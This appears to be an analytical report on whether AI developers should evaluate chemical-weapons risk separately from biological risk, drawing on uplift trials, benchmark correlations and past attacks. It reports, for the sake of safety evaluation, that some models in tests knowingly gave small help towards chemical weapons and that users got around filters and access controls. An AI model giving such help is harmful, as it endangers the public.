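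Total deaths seems the better measure if every death counts equally, and it favours putting biological weapons first. A fixed toll makes more sense for a government preparing for the attacks it is likely to face. In the example, a successful chemical attack happens every year, but a successful biological attack happens once in a thousand years, so nearly every government would see none.

The higher number of expected deaths from biological weapons also depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance were 1 in 15,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected toll from biological and chemical weapons would be the same, at two deaths a year. No non-state group has ever caused a pandemic, so nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

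The argument for putting biology first can hold despite a large mistake about how much AI models add to the chemical threat, as long as its estimates of severity and success are roughly right. Raising the invented share due to AI for chemical weapons from 10% to 100% would bring the expected deaths to only 20 a year, far below the 300 for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that this share would depend on how much the model helped and on what the attacker would have done without it. An uplift trial can give some idea of this, but Anthropic has published such trials only for biology, so no comparable test supports its low estimate for chemical weapons.

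### How far the severity argument reaches

The pandemics on Anthropic's list were natural. They show how much damage a contagious disease can do, but give little evidence of how likely an attacker is to produce one that spreads.

The severity argument also applies only to contagious biological weapons. With anthrax or a toxin, as with a chemical agent, the toll depends on how much the attacker releases and how many people it reaches. Anthropic's wording is consistent with this, since it gives priority to threats "with pandemic potential". The argument is a good reason to test for help with contagious pathogens first, but not to test for toxins before nerve agents.

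The claim about detection is weaker than the claim about severity. In the same chapter of the February report, Anthropic cited the possible lack of early warning as a reason for concern about both biological and chemical attacks. The two positions are compatible if the first chemical attack comes without warning and only later ones are easier to stop, but then detection doesn't help the people hurt in the first attack.

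Biological projects also take long enough to give others time to notice. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would have to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. The American research organisation RAND (2026) proposed nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attack, two of which rely on monitoring how people use models and on sharing warning signs between companies and governments. So there are chances to detect both chemical and biological weapons before an attack. They differ more after an attack, because an epidemic can keep growing, whereas a chemical release stops causing new casualties once the agent disperses.

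### What past attacks show

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from public sources, lists more than 180,000 attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2017. Attackers used a chemical as the main weapon in about 320 of them and a biological agent in about 35. Chemical attacks were therefore roughly nine times as common, though the two kinds together made up only about 0.2% of the total. The chemical category includes ordinary poisonings, and most of the attacks in it were nothing like a military nerve-agent attack.

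In the best-known chemical attack, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. At least 13 people died and more than 5,000 sought medical care. The cult had used sarin nine months earlier in the city of Matsumoto, in an attack that killed eight people.

Biological attacks by non-state groups have killed fewer people. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed no one. Aum Shinrikyo also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but caused no known casualties.

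Past attacks favour testing for chemical weapons first, since chemical attacks have been more frequent and deadlier than biological ones, but half a century of records provides very little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If terrorists could be expected to start one pandemic per century, with a million deaths each time, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none in the 48 years of database records used here, although the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Anthropic described past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists as "rare with limited casualties", which is consistent with its concern about a much larger attack.

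The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives mixed support to the claim about detection. The police had nine months after the Matsumoto attack to stop the group, but they did not prevent the Tokyo attack. However, the two attacks together killed about 20 people, far fewer than a catastrophe on Anthropic's scale, and the arrests after Tokyo ended the cult's weapons programme. It does seem hard for a small group to cause a catastrophe that large with chemicals, but it would be unwise to count on catching the group after its first attack.

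The cult's failures with biology can support either side. It had money and trained scientists, yet it succeeded only with chemicals. This suggests that a biological attack is unlikely to succeed, which lowers the expected harm. But it also suggests that expertise was a serious obstacle, so a capable model might have helped the cult more with biology than with chemistry.

States are possible users too, as well as non-state groups. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, by Anthropic, cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive programmes for both biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic warned that access to the raw abilities of frontier models could speed up these programmes. That warning covers chemistry too, but when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, it blocked almost all biology queries as a precaution.

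### Knowledge or materials

Anthropic's distinction between knowledge and materials explains why it left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the February report, but not why biology should come before chemistry, because Anthropic put both on the knowledge side. If Anthropic was right to do so, a model's knowledge of chemical weapons matters, and a developer can learn something by testing for it.

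Laboratory work in biology relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. If beginners can't do without these skills, good written advice from a model may not be enough. Anthropic reported that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

The internet-only group did well in Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory trial, and Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people had supposed. If beginners can do the work without a model, more of them might succeed, but less of their success would be due to AI.

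A larger laboratory study by the research group Active Site in 2025 did not settle the question either. "Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?", an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. The study is therefore less reassuring about later models, because developers can improve a model's advice more easily than they can give a beginner laboratory practice.

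Materials still matter in biology too. RAND concluded that cutting off key materials and information might stop a lone individual with few resources, and recommended wider screening of the products and customers involved. Anthropic's claim is easier to defend if it means that knowledge is a larger part of the problem in biology than in nuclear weapons, where an attacker with all the necessary knowledge still needs material that governments guard closely.

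### Whether smaller, likelier attacks deserve tests too

*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) objects that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A similar objection applies to model testing. A developer that ranks hazards by their worst imaginable outcome will spend its effort on events that may never happen, and may overlook chemical attacks, which have already happened several times. A chemical attack that killed 50 people with a model's help would be a disaster, even if a pandemic would be far worse.

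The usual reply is that testing resources are limited. Human trials are expensive, few experts have the right background, and developers often have only weeks before a release. If a company can afford only one human trial, the severity argument is a good reason to focus it on a contagious pathogen.

The reply is much less convincing for tests that need little money or staff. Google DeepMind and xAI have both run public question sets on chemistry, and Anthropic already runs an organic chemistry benchmark to measure how useful its models are. Question sets can't replace a trial, but their use shows that a shortage of money or people does not fully explain why a developer would have no automated test at all.

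The value of the next test also depends on how much harm it might prevent, for example by leading the company to add a safeguard, so a developer can't judge it from the size of the hazard alone. In the invented example, suppose that one more biology test would cut the expected biological harm by only 0.01%, because the company already knows that it needs strong safeguards. That would prevent 0.03 deaths a year. A first chemistry test that cut the expected chemical harm by 2% would prevent 0.04. The chemistry test would prevent slightly more deaths, even though the expected biological harm is 150 times greater.

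These percentages are invented too, and a developer that expected another biology test to reveal something important could reasonably reach the opposite answer. But the example shows that the greater danger of biological weapons isn't enough to justify biology-only testing. The next biology test must also be worth more than the first chemistry test, which becomes harder to believe as a developer runs more biology tests.

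### What observed misuse shows

Developers can also look at what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model). It has no heading for chemical weapons.

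The biological part describes five cases, three involving research on viruses, including bird flu, and two involving venoms and toxins. The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In the bird flu case, safety filters blocked the work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. In the toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds.

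Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that institutions linked to states of concern are getting around its access controls to do research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

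A case at Google sounds closer to the scenario that developers fear. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* reports that, according to Google, someone tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from its AI model, Gemini. The attempt shows interest, but not that the person had the skill or materials to go further.

These cases show that people ask AI models about dangerous biology. They are weak evidence of how often someone attempts a biological attack, and the expected-harm calculation depends on that rate. Two of the cases also involve toxins, which can't cause a pandemic, and pandemic risk is the reason for putting biology first.

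The six conventional-weapons cases are more relevant to testing priorities. They include guidance software for rockets and a system for a swarm of attack drones. Alongside the report, Anthropic's researchers developed new tests of models' capabilities in conventional weapons development, and the company recently launched filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. None of these weapons could cause a pandemic, yet Anthropic found the resources to test for them, so in practice it does not rank hazards by their worst outcome alone.

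One possible explanation for the lack of a chemical heading, and the simplest, is that Anthropic saw little or no serious chemical misuse. That would fit with how rare chemical attacks are, and refusals may also have discouraged people from trying.

Chemical misuse may also have taken place without Anthropic noticing it. Its biology filter flagged the chikungunya virus case, and a company will find more misuse in the areas its filters cover. Even the biology filters have not always been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026.

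Selection could have had the same effect. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, so it might have left out a crude request for a chemical weapon that the model refused. The sorting matters too, because Anthropic put toxins under biology, although the chemical weapons treaty also covers some of them. Anthropic could also have held back chemical cases because they were sensitive. It did withhold the names of institutions, countries and specific agents in the biological cases, but nothing in the report suggests that it removed a whole category.

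Selection and sorting have the best support, because Anthropic described its selection openly and anyone can see where it put the toxins. Neither rules out the simple explanation that there was little to report. However, the models do not always refuse. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found in tests of certain computer-use settings that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The tests involved no real attackers, so they don't show how often people ask for such help. Anthropic could give a better idea of that by publishing how many chemical-weapons cases its investigators opened and how they found them.

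## The argument for testing chemical weapons separately

Even a developer that puts biological weapons first may need to know how much its model adds to the chemical threat. OpenAI uses biology tests to rate both hazards. The argument for separate chemistry tests is that biology results are an unreliable guide to chemical risk, because weapons work in the two fields takes partly different skills and a model may be better at one than the other.

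A test result in biology doesn't necessarily hold in chemistry, or vice versa, even though the two fields share many laboratory techniques, both cover toxins, and a developer could use much of the same software to run both sets of tests.

### How a proxy evaluation works

A developer that uses biology as a proxy for chemistry assumes that a model's abilities in the two fields are similar and sets a threshold on the biology score. If a model scores above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards for both hazards; otherwise, it concludes that neither hazard needs them.

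Using biology tests to judge chemical-weapons risk works if models that do better in biology generally do better in chemistry too, and if the biology threshold is low enough that a model reaches it before becoming dangerous in chemistry. Both conditions have to hold for each new model, including models trained differently from earlier ones.

Changes in training could easily break the link. Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. Ho and Berg think the needs of unlearning may have shaped WMDP, the public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. If a developer applied unlearning only to biology, the biology score would fall but the model might keep most of its chemistry. The biology test would then give no warning of the chemical hazard, which would have hardly changed. Extra training for drug discovery could instead raise a model's ability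 in chemistry with little effect on its virology score.

A biology score is also only indirect evidence about biological weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, distinguishes success at a task from a change in a credible path to harm. To assess that change, evaluators have to identify the attacker, what that person can already do, and which bottleneck the model removes. A developer that uses biology questions to rate a model's chemical-weapons risk therefore makes two inferences, one from answering questions to weapons work and another from biology to chemistry. If the bottlenecks differ between the fields, the second inference can fail even when the first is sound.

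### One alarm line and two invented models

In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, the blogger osint4cbrne pictures the problem as a single alarm threshold based on the biology score, while the chemistry score rises unnoticed. Two hypothetical models show how this could happen. Suppose a score of 70 out of 100 is worrying in either field, but the developer tests only biology.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
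|---|---|---|
| Biology score | 78 | 66 |
| Chemistry score, which nobody measures | 61 | 74 |
| Alarm at 70 in biology | Sounds | Silent |
| Safeguards the developer adds | Biological and chemical | None |
| Safeguards the model needs | Biological | Chemical |

The developer gives Model A unnecessary chemical safeguards, which may annoy some chemists. It also releases Model B without chemical safeguards, although Model B needs them. Model B is weaker in biology, so it passes the only test, which covers biology, and the developer has no reason to look further.

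An alarm line at 65 would have caught Model B, but the developer can't know that 65 is low enough without some data on chemistry scores. A much lower line would probably catch any dangerous model, but it would also flag many harmless ones. So even a developer that prefers the proxy has to test chemistry occasionally to check where the line belongs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no chemical-risk evaluations, internal or external, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

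### Where chemistry differs

Many biology tests concern a named agent, such as a pathogen or a toxin. A chemical's name is a less reliable guide to its danger, because the risk also depends on how someone makes it, how much they make, how people are exposed to it and what it is for. Some substances are manageable in a laboratory but dangerous in bulk, and the same knowledge can help a drug company, an accident investigator or a poisoner.

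Scale matters more for chemical weapons than for biological ones because a chemical doesn't multiply, so an attacker has to make or obtain the whole amount. Scaling up production is a separate engineering problem, and a virology test is unlikely to show whether a model can help with it.

Testing a model's chemistry by asking about each of several hundred dangerous substances mostly measures recall. A model can identify a compound as poisonous, as any safety leaflet would, and still be no help in planning an experiment or working out why one failed. No list can cover all possible molecules either, so evaluators also need to know how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. Biology has a similar problem, because researchers can design proteins and genetic sequences that are not on any list.

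The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses biological and chemical weapons separately, uses WMDP's chemistry questions but cautions that a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help with a real weapon. Tests of ordinary chemistry can measure more than recall. In *ChemDeduce* (2026), for example, a model identifies an unknown chemical by planning simulated experiments and revising its ideas after each result. This shows that researchers can measure practical reasoning in chemistry without dangerous material, although *ChemDeduce* is not a weapons test.

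Chemists also get much of their information from images and instrument readings, such as the look of a mixture or a spectrum. This information is hard to put fully into words, so a text-only test can miss some of what a model can do. Biologists rely on images too, but a model that can interpret a picture of infected cells may not be able to interpret a spectrum.

Amazon has tried to fill part of this gap. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test set for which experts collected images of chemicals and wrote prompts about each one. The set includes correct answers to the safe prompts and rules for refusing the dangerous ones. It tests image understanding and refusal together, but it is still organised by substance, so it may not show whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment.

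Finally, people design tests around the problems they know. Biologists naturally think of growth and transmission, and may overlook obstacles that a chemist would find obvious. For the chemical assessment in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, Shanghai AI Lab adapted an approach written for biological threats and defined novices by how little biology they knew. It tested whether models could find mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, because carrying out the work is often the main barrier for an attacker, but it ran no equivalent test in chemistry. The laboratory said it gave priority to biology. As a result, its chemistry tests covered knowledge, toxicity prediction and refusals, but not practical troubleshooting.

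These differences are good reasons to write different questions for chemistry, but they don't prove that models would perform differently on them. A strong science student often does well in both subjects, even though the exams have little in common.

### Whether biology and chemistry scores rise together

Those who defend using biology tests as a proxy for chemistry tests can argue that general improvements in reasoning and scientific knowledge may raise a model's scores in both subjects. If so, a biology test partly measures general ability and gives developers a good deal of information about the model's ability in chemistry.

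The Shanghai laboratory's results support this argument. The laboratory ran WMDP's biology and chemistry questions on 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, giving 21 pairs of scores. The correlation between the biology and chemistry scores is about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, so differences in biology scores account for about three quarters of the variation in chemistry scores.

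However, much of that correlation comes from small models that did badly in both subjects. Among the 11 results of at least 83% in biology, the correlation drops to about 0.57. A narrower range normally lowers a correlation, but developers of leading models have to make their judgements within such a range. Those 11 results are within five points of each other in biology but spread over almost 15 points in chemistry. The table shows six of them.

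| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 87.1% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 83.0% | 64.7% |

An alarm set at 86% in biology would have missed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best chemistry score, making it a real example of Model B. It would also have missed DeepSeek-V3, which came third in chemistry, but would have flagged o4-mini, which came first in biology and only sixth in chemistry.

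A threshold of 86% is a convenient choice for showing the problem. If the laboratory had set the threshold at the human expert score in biology, 60.5%, every model would have triggered a warning. Every model also beat the expert score in chemistry, 43.3%, so the biology warning would have been correct for chemistry each time. The biology test is most likely to fail as a proxy for chemistry when models score close to the threshold.

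Some of the mismatches are probably chance. For the same two question sets, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives margins of error of about two points either way in biology and more than four in chemistry, which has fewer questions. Given those margins, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 7.6-point lead over o4-mini in chemistry is unlikely to be luck, but o4-mini's 2.5-point lead in biology could be. The four models in that report ranked in the same order in both subjects, which supports using the proxy. But the gaps between them differed, with Qwen3-Coder about three points behind the best model in biology and almost 11 behind in chemistry.

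These correlations are weaker evidence about practical skill than about quiz results. Both question sets are multiple choice, so a model that handles the format well scores higher on both. Greater general ability also doesn't improve performance equally in every subject. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports that current models are considerably weaker in chemistry than in fields such as history or programming, though it does not compare chemistry with biology.

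### Which alarm would sound first

Using biology tests as an imperfect proxy for chemistry tests might still be safe if models always became dangerous in biology first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers some evidence for that order. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and compared models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', while performance in chemistry was "quickly catching up".

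But the institute's experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 45% in both would have outscored the biologists but not the chemists, so some of the apparent lag may come from a higher bar in chemistry. On WMDP, chemistry looks further ahead than biology. The best model score was 36 points above the expert baseline in chemistry and 27 points above it in biology, though each baseline came from only two experts and is also uncertain. Which field raises concern first depends a good deal on who wrote the questions and where they set the threshold.

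The two risks may also grow at different speeds. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of Concordia AI's work, the highest score on Concordia's risk index rose over a year by 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical ones. This fits the view that biological risks are growing faster, but the index combines models' ability with how well they refuse, so it can't show how much of the rise came from ability.

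Refusals are even harder to predict from one field to the other. On one set of harmful questions, all 21 of the Shanghai laboratory's results showed fewer refusals in chemistry than in biology. GPT-4o, for example, refused 93% of the biology questions and 10% of the chemistry ones. On another set, with more elaborate prompts, 18 of the 21 results showed more refusals in chemistry. A developer therefore can't infer a model's refusal rate in chemistry from its rate in biology. The results don't show that models generally refuse more readily in one field than in the other, because the questions may not have been equally dangerous in both.

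### A trial across all four kinds of weapon

The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial at Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science write attack plans, each for one kind of weapon. Some had only ordinary internet search, and others had a model that Amazon had not yet released. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

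Amazon counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological results met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science in people's plans, but it helped them revise the operational side, and that improvement came close to the standard.

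The experts also rated the model's instructions as expert level or better in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans, but in only 19% of the biological ones. Gupta and colleagues concluded that developers must evaluate each domain independently. If Amazon had tested only biology, it would have found no material uplift and missed the radiological problem. That problem led Amazon to change the model's training and filters before release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

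This is strong evidence against using biology to rate all four kinds of weapon, but weaker evidence about chemistry. The trial confirmed no material uplift for chemical weapons either, so on that measure a biology test would have correctly predicted the chemical result. The gap between 69% and 19% is large, but each subject had its own scenario and technical experts, so the chemical task may have been easier to explain, or the chemists may have been more generous.

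The trial also covered only one model, so it can't show whether the two abilities rise together from one model to the next. Successive models could improve in both while remaining better at chemistry than at biology. A developer could then keep using biology tests as a proxy for chemistry and lower the biology threshold to compensate, but it would have to test chemistry to measure the gap.

### Whether erring on the safe side is enough

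If biology tests do show danger before chemistry tests would, using them as a proxy for chemical risk leads to extra caution, which is enough for some decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as having reached the lower of their two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A chemistry test could hardly change that decision, so omitting it makes little difference in that case.

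The higher thresholds are different because both companies have concluded that their flagship models remain below them, and an early warning is reassuring only after it has been triggered. The same applies to developers whose models are still below the lower threshold. In both cases, a model that is unusually strong in chemistry could pass the tests for the same reason as Model B.

Even when biology results correctly show that a model needs safeguards, they don't show which kinds of chemistry help would matter most in an attack. The people who build the filters need to know this, because otherwise a filter could block harmless chemistry while letting through help that is more useful to an attacker.

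### Whether the lower death toll settles the matter

Supporters of separate testing accept that no chemical weapon is known to do as much harm as a pandemic. They argue that chemistry has its own risks, which developers should understand even if the worst case is much smaller. Some people think the dispute is unimportant because of this difference in harm, and that better biology tests would matter more than a few missed chemical abilities.

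The reply is right about measurement, because the number of people a chemical weapon could kill has no bearing on whether a biology score indicates what a model can do in chemistry. The potential death toll matters when deciding how much to spend on finding out what the model can do.

Another answer is that developers may be wrong to focus on mass attacks. An attacker who wants to kill particular people doesn't need a weapon that spreads. Bad ideas and laboratory problems have held back past chemical attackers, and a model might help attackers overcome both. A separate chemistry test would not necessarily cover targeted killings. In Amazon's trial, for example, every chemical plan had to aim for at least 100 casualties. A developer could reasonably treat targeted poisoning as ordinary violent crime, outside a policy on catastrophic risks, but it would then need another way to find out whether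 its model makes such killings easier.

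## The argument for leaving tests to outside bodies

A developer can agree that chemical weapons need their own tests but want another organization to run them. Anthropic took that position in May 2025, when it left testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks to its partners.

The practical case for leaving these tests to outside bodies is that few people know weapons chemistry, realistic trials are slow and expensive, and some questions and results are too dangerous to publish. The shortage of experts gives companies a reason to share them, but dangerous results only need to be kept private, whoever ran the test.

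### Who has the expertise

Doctors and universities study dangerous pathogens to treat disease, so a company can find many virologists who have never worked on weapons. Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so most people who know them well have worked in defence laboratories, helped destroy old stockpiles, or worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states keep to the chemical weapons treaty. A company without such people can still write chemistry questions, but it may not know which ones would matter to an attacker.

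Both Anthropic and OpenAI were recruiting in this area by March 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). Anthropic's job advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, was for someone with a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. The company welcomed a background at the OPCW or a national laboratory and offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year.

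The first duty Anthropic listed for the job was to design ways of testing what models can do with chemical weapons and explosives. But the same person would also review user traffic for signs of misuse, help engineers build filters and respond to urgent cases, which could leave little time for testing. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic that July for people to prevent misuse of its models, including analysts for chemicals and explosives and for radiological and nuclear harms.

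OpenAI put less weight on chemistry. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* was for research engineers to design and maintain tests in several areas, including CBRN weapons, and listed no qualification in chemistry. Axios reported a salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher specialising in these risks. OpenAI did want an expert in both biological and chemical risks for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* post, but the work was to lead red teaming for biosafety and help shape "biology-relevant test plans". Someone hired partly for knowledge of chemical weapons could end up testing mostly biology, which is also the focus of the tests in OpenAI's system cards.

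A job advertisement doesn't show that a company filled the post or that any tests followed. But companies that can offer these salaries can probably attract some specialists, and Anthropic had three chemists among its red teamers by September 2026. A lack of expertise therefore explains Anthropic's position in May 2025 better than it would explain the same position today.

Axios concluded that talent is flocking to private companies instead of government. If that is true of weapons chemists, a developer that leaves chemical-weapons testing to government institutes while hiring from the same small pool of specialists makes those institutes less able to do it.

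In the opinion piece *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) argues that no one in government matches the technical depth of the companies' new specialists. Yet Sofi also credits the OPCW, which has no authority over AI developers, with the deepest relevant expertise. Both claims can be true if the rarest skill is combining knowledge of chemical weapons with experience in testing AI models. A career chemical-defence expert may never have tested a language model, and an engineer who tests models every day may not recognise a useful answer about chemical weapons. Either a company or a government can have two such people work together, so this shortage is a stronger argument for joint work than for leaving the whole task to outsiders.

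### What a realistic trial takes

Cost is a better reason for not running laboratory trials than for not asking models chemistry questions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes model evaluations as much cheaper and easier to repeat than laboratory uplift studies.

In the Active Site study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models.

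One of the trial's researchers explained the reason for it in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no lessons in laboratory technique. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

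Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. However, none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

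People with models did tend to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with models than without them got that far. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier for a beginner to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of the help they got, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

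A chemistry benchmark could similarly overstate what a beginner can accomplish, but nobody can tell from a biology trial by how much. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Even with 153 participants, the trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A more conclusive study would need more people, more time or easier tasks.

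### Money and time

The trial's published design allows a rough minimum estimate of what it would cost to pay the participants. They attended 37 sessions on average, so they spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At $15 an hour, the minimum wage in Massachusetts, where the trial took place, they would earn about $340,000 in total. That is less than the top salary Axios reported for one OpenAI risk researcher. The full cost would be much larger, because the trial also needed a laboratory, materials, an independent statistician, staff to carry samples so that the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from, and a committee to check attendance. Still, a company with billions of dollars in revenue could pay many times that minimum.

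Finding time for a laboratory trial is harder. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and the organisers added both to the available models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. SecureBio, by contrast, had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial before each release would fall far behind its competitors.

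One study can't keep up with every release, so it makes sense for several companies to share an outside trial of how far a model's good answers turn into practical success. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, it has also supported virology and bacterial benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The companies could pay for chemical studies in the same way.

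A shared trial gives less information about any one model. Participants in the Active Site study could switch between three companies' models, so the main comparison measures the effect of access to all of them. A company would still need its own tests to learn whether its next model was unusually good at chemistry.

Government laboratories can take part too. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work. Their task was again biological. They used bacteria to produce a harmless marker substance and confirmed the result with chemists' instruments.

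The chemical uplift trials by Meta and Amazon stopped at written plans, so they didn't test whether beginners could carry out the chemistry. Signature Science, a contractor that helped to develop Anthropic's virology tasks, has published the abstract of a RAND study based on interviews with 16 people who have run uplift studies. The abstract lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labour among their fields, and doesn't mention chemistry. The list may be incomplete, but the omission fits with how little published experience there is to draw on.

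### Legal limits on practical chemistry

A direct laboratory test of chemical-weapons uplift would require beginners to make a chemical weapon, which no company may do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, allows work with the most tightly controlled chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, in limited amounts and under government control. Member states must apply the ban to people and companies through their own laws. In the United States, making or possessing a chemical weapon is a federal crime.

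A state can let a defence laboratory handle real agents to develop detectors, antidotes or protective clothing. That gives government chemists an advantage over almost anyone a company could train from scratch. But neither a government nor a company could give nerve agents to untrained volunteers, so a trial with beginners would have to use a harmless substitute, as researchers do in biology. The government's main advantage would be in choosing the substitute, because people who have worked with the real agent can better judge whether a substitute presents the same difficulties.

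Safety would limit chemistry trials even if they didn't involve chemical weapons. In the Active Site study, beginners chose their own materials and worked without technical guidance. Choosing the wrong material in a biology experiment may only kill some cells, but in a chemistry laboratory it could start a fire or release a toxic gas. Closer supervision would reduce that danger but also give participants help that a lone attacker wouldn't have.

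The law also limits access to information. OpenAI restricted its researcher post to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the work may involve technical data under American export controls. An AI company that recruits around the world therefore has a smaller pool of candidates for this work than for most of its research. Export rules make it harder to staff a team of chemical-weapons specialists or to share the team's work with a foreign contractor, though they don't prevent a company from testing.

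### Why questions and results can be dangerous

A realistic test question can itself be an information hazard. To test whether a model can help an attacker past a difficult step, the evaluator has to know which step is difficult and describe it well enough for the model to respond. The marking guide contains a correct answer. An attacker who obtained a full set of questions and answers would have a list of common problems and their solutions, even if the model failed every question.

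Test results can be dangerous even without technical detail. If a developer reported that its model was weak at most parts of a chemical attack but excellent at one, readers would learn which part to ask it for help with. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about "attention hazards" as well as information hazards. An attention hazard is a statement that points people towards a dangerous possibility they might otherwise have overlooked.

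Evaluators also have a scientific reason to keep questions private. If the questions appear online, developers may unintentionally include them in training data, and later models will score well by reproducing memorized answers, so their scores will overstate their ability. This problem affects harmless tests as much as dangerous ones, and evaluators can reduce it by publishing one example and keeping the rest private.

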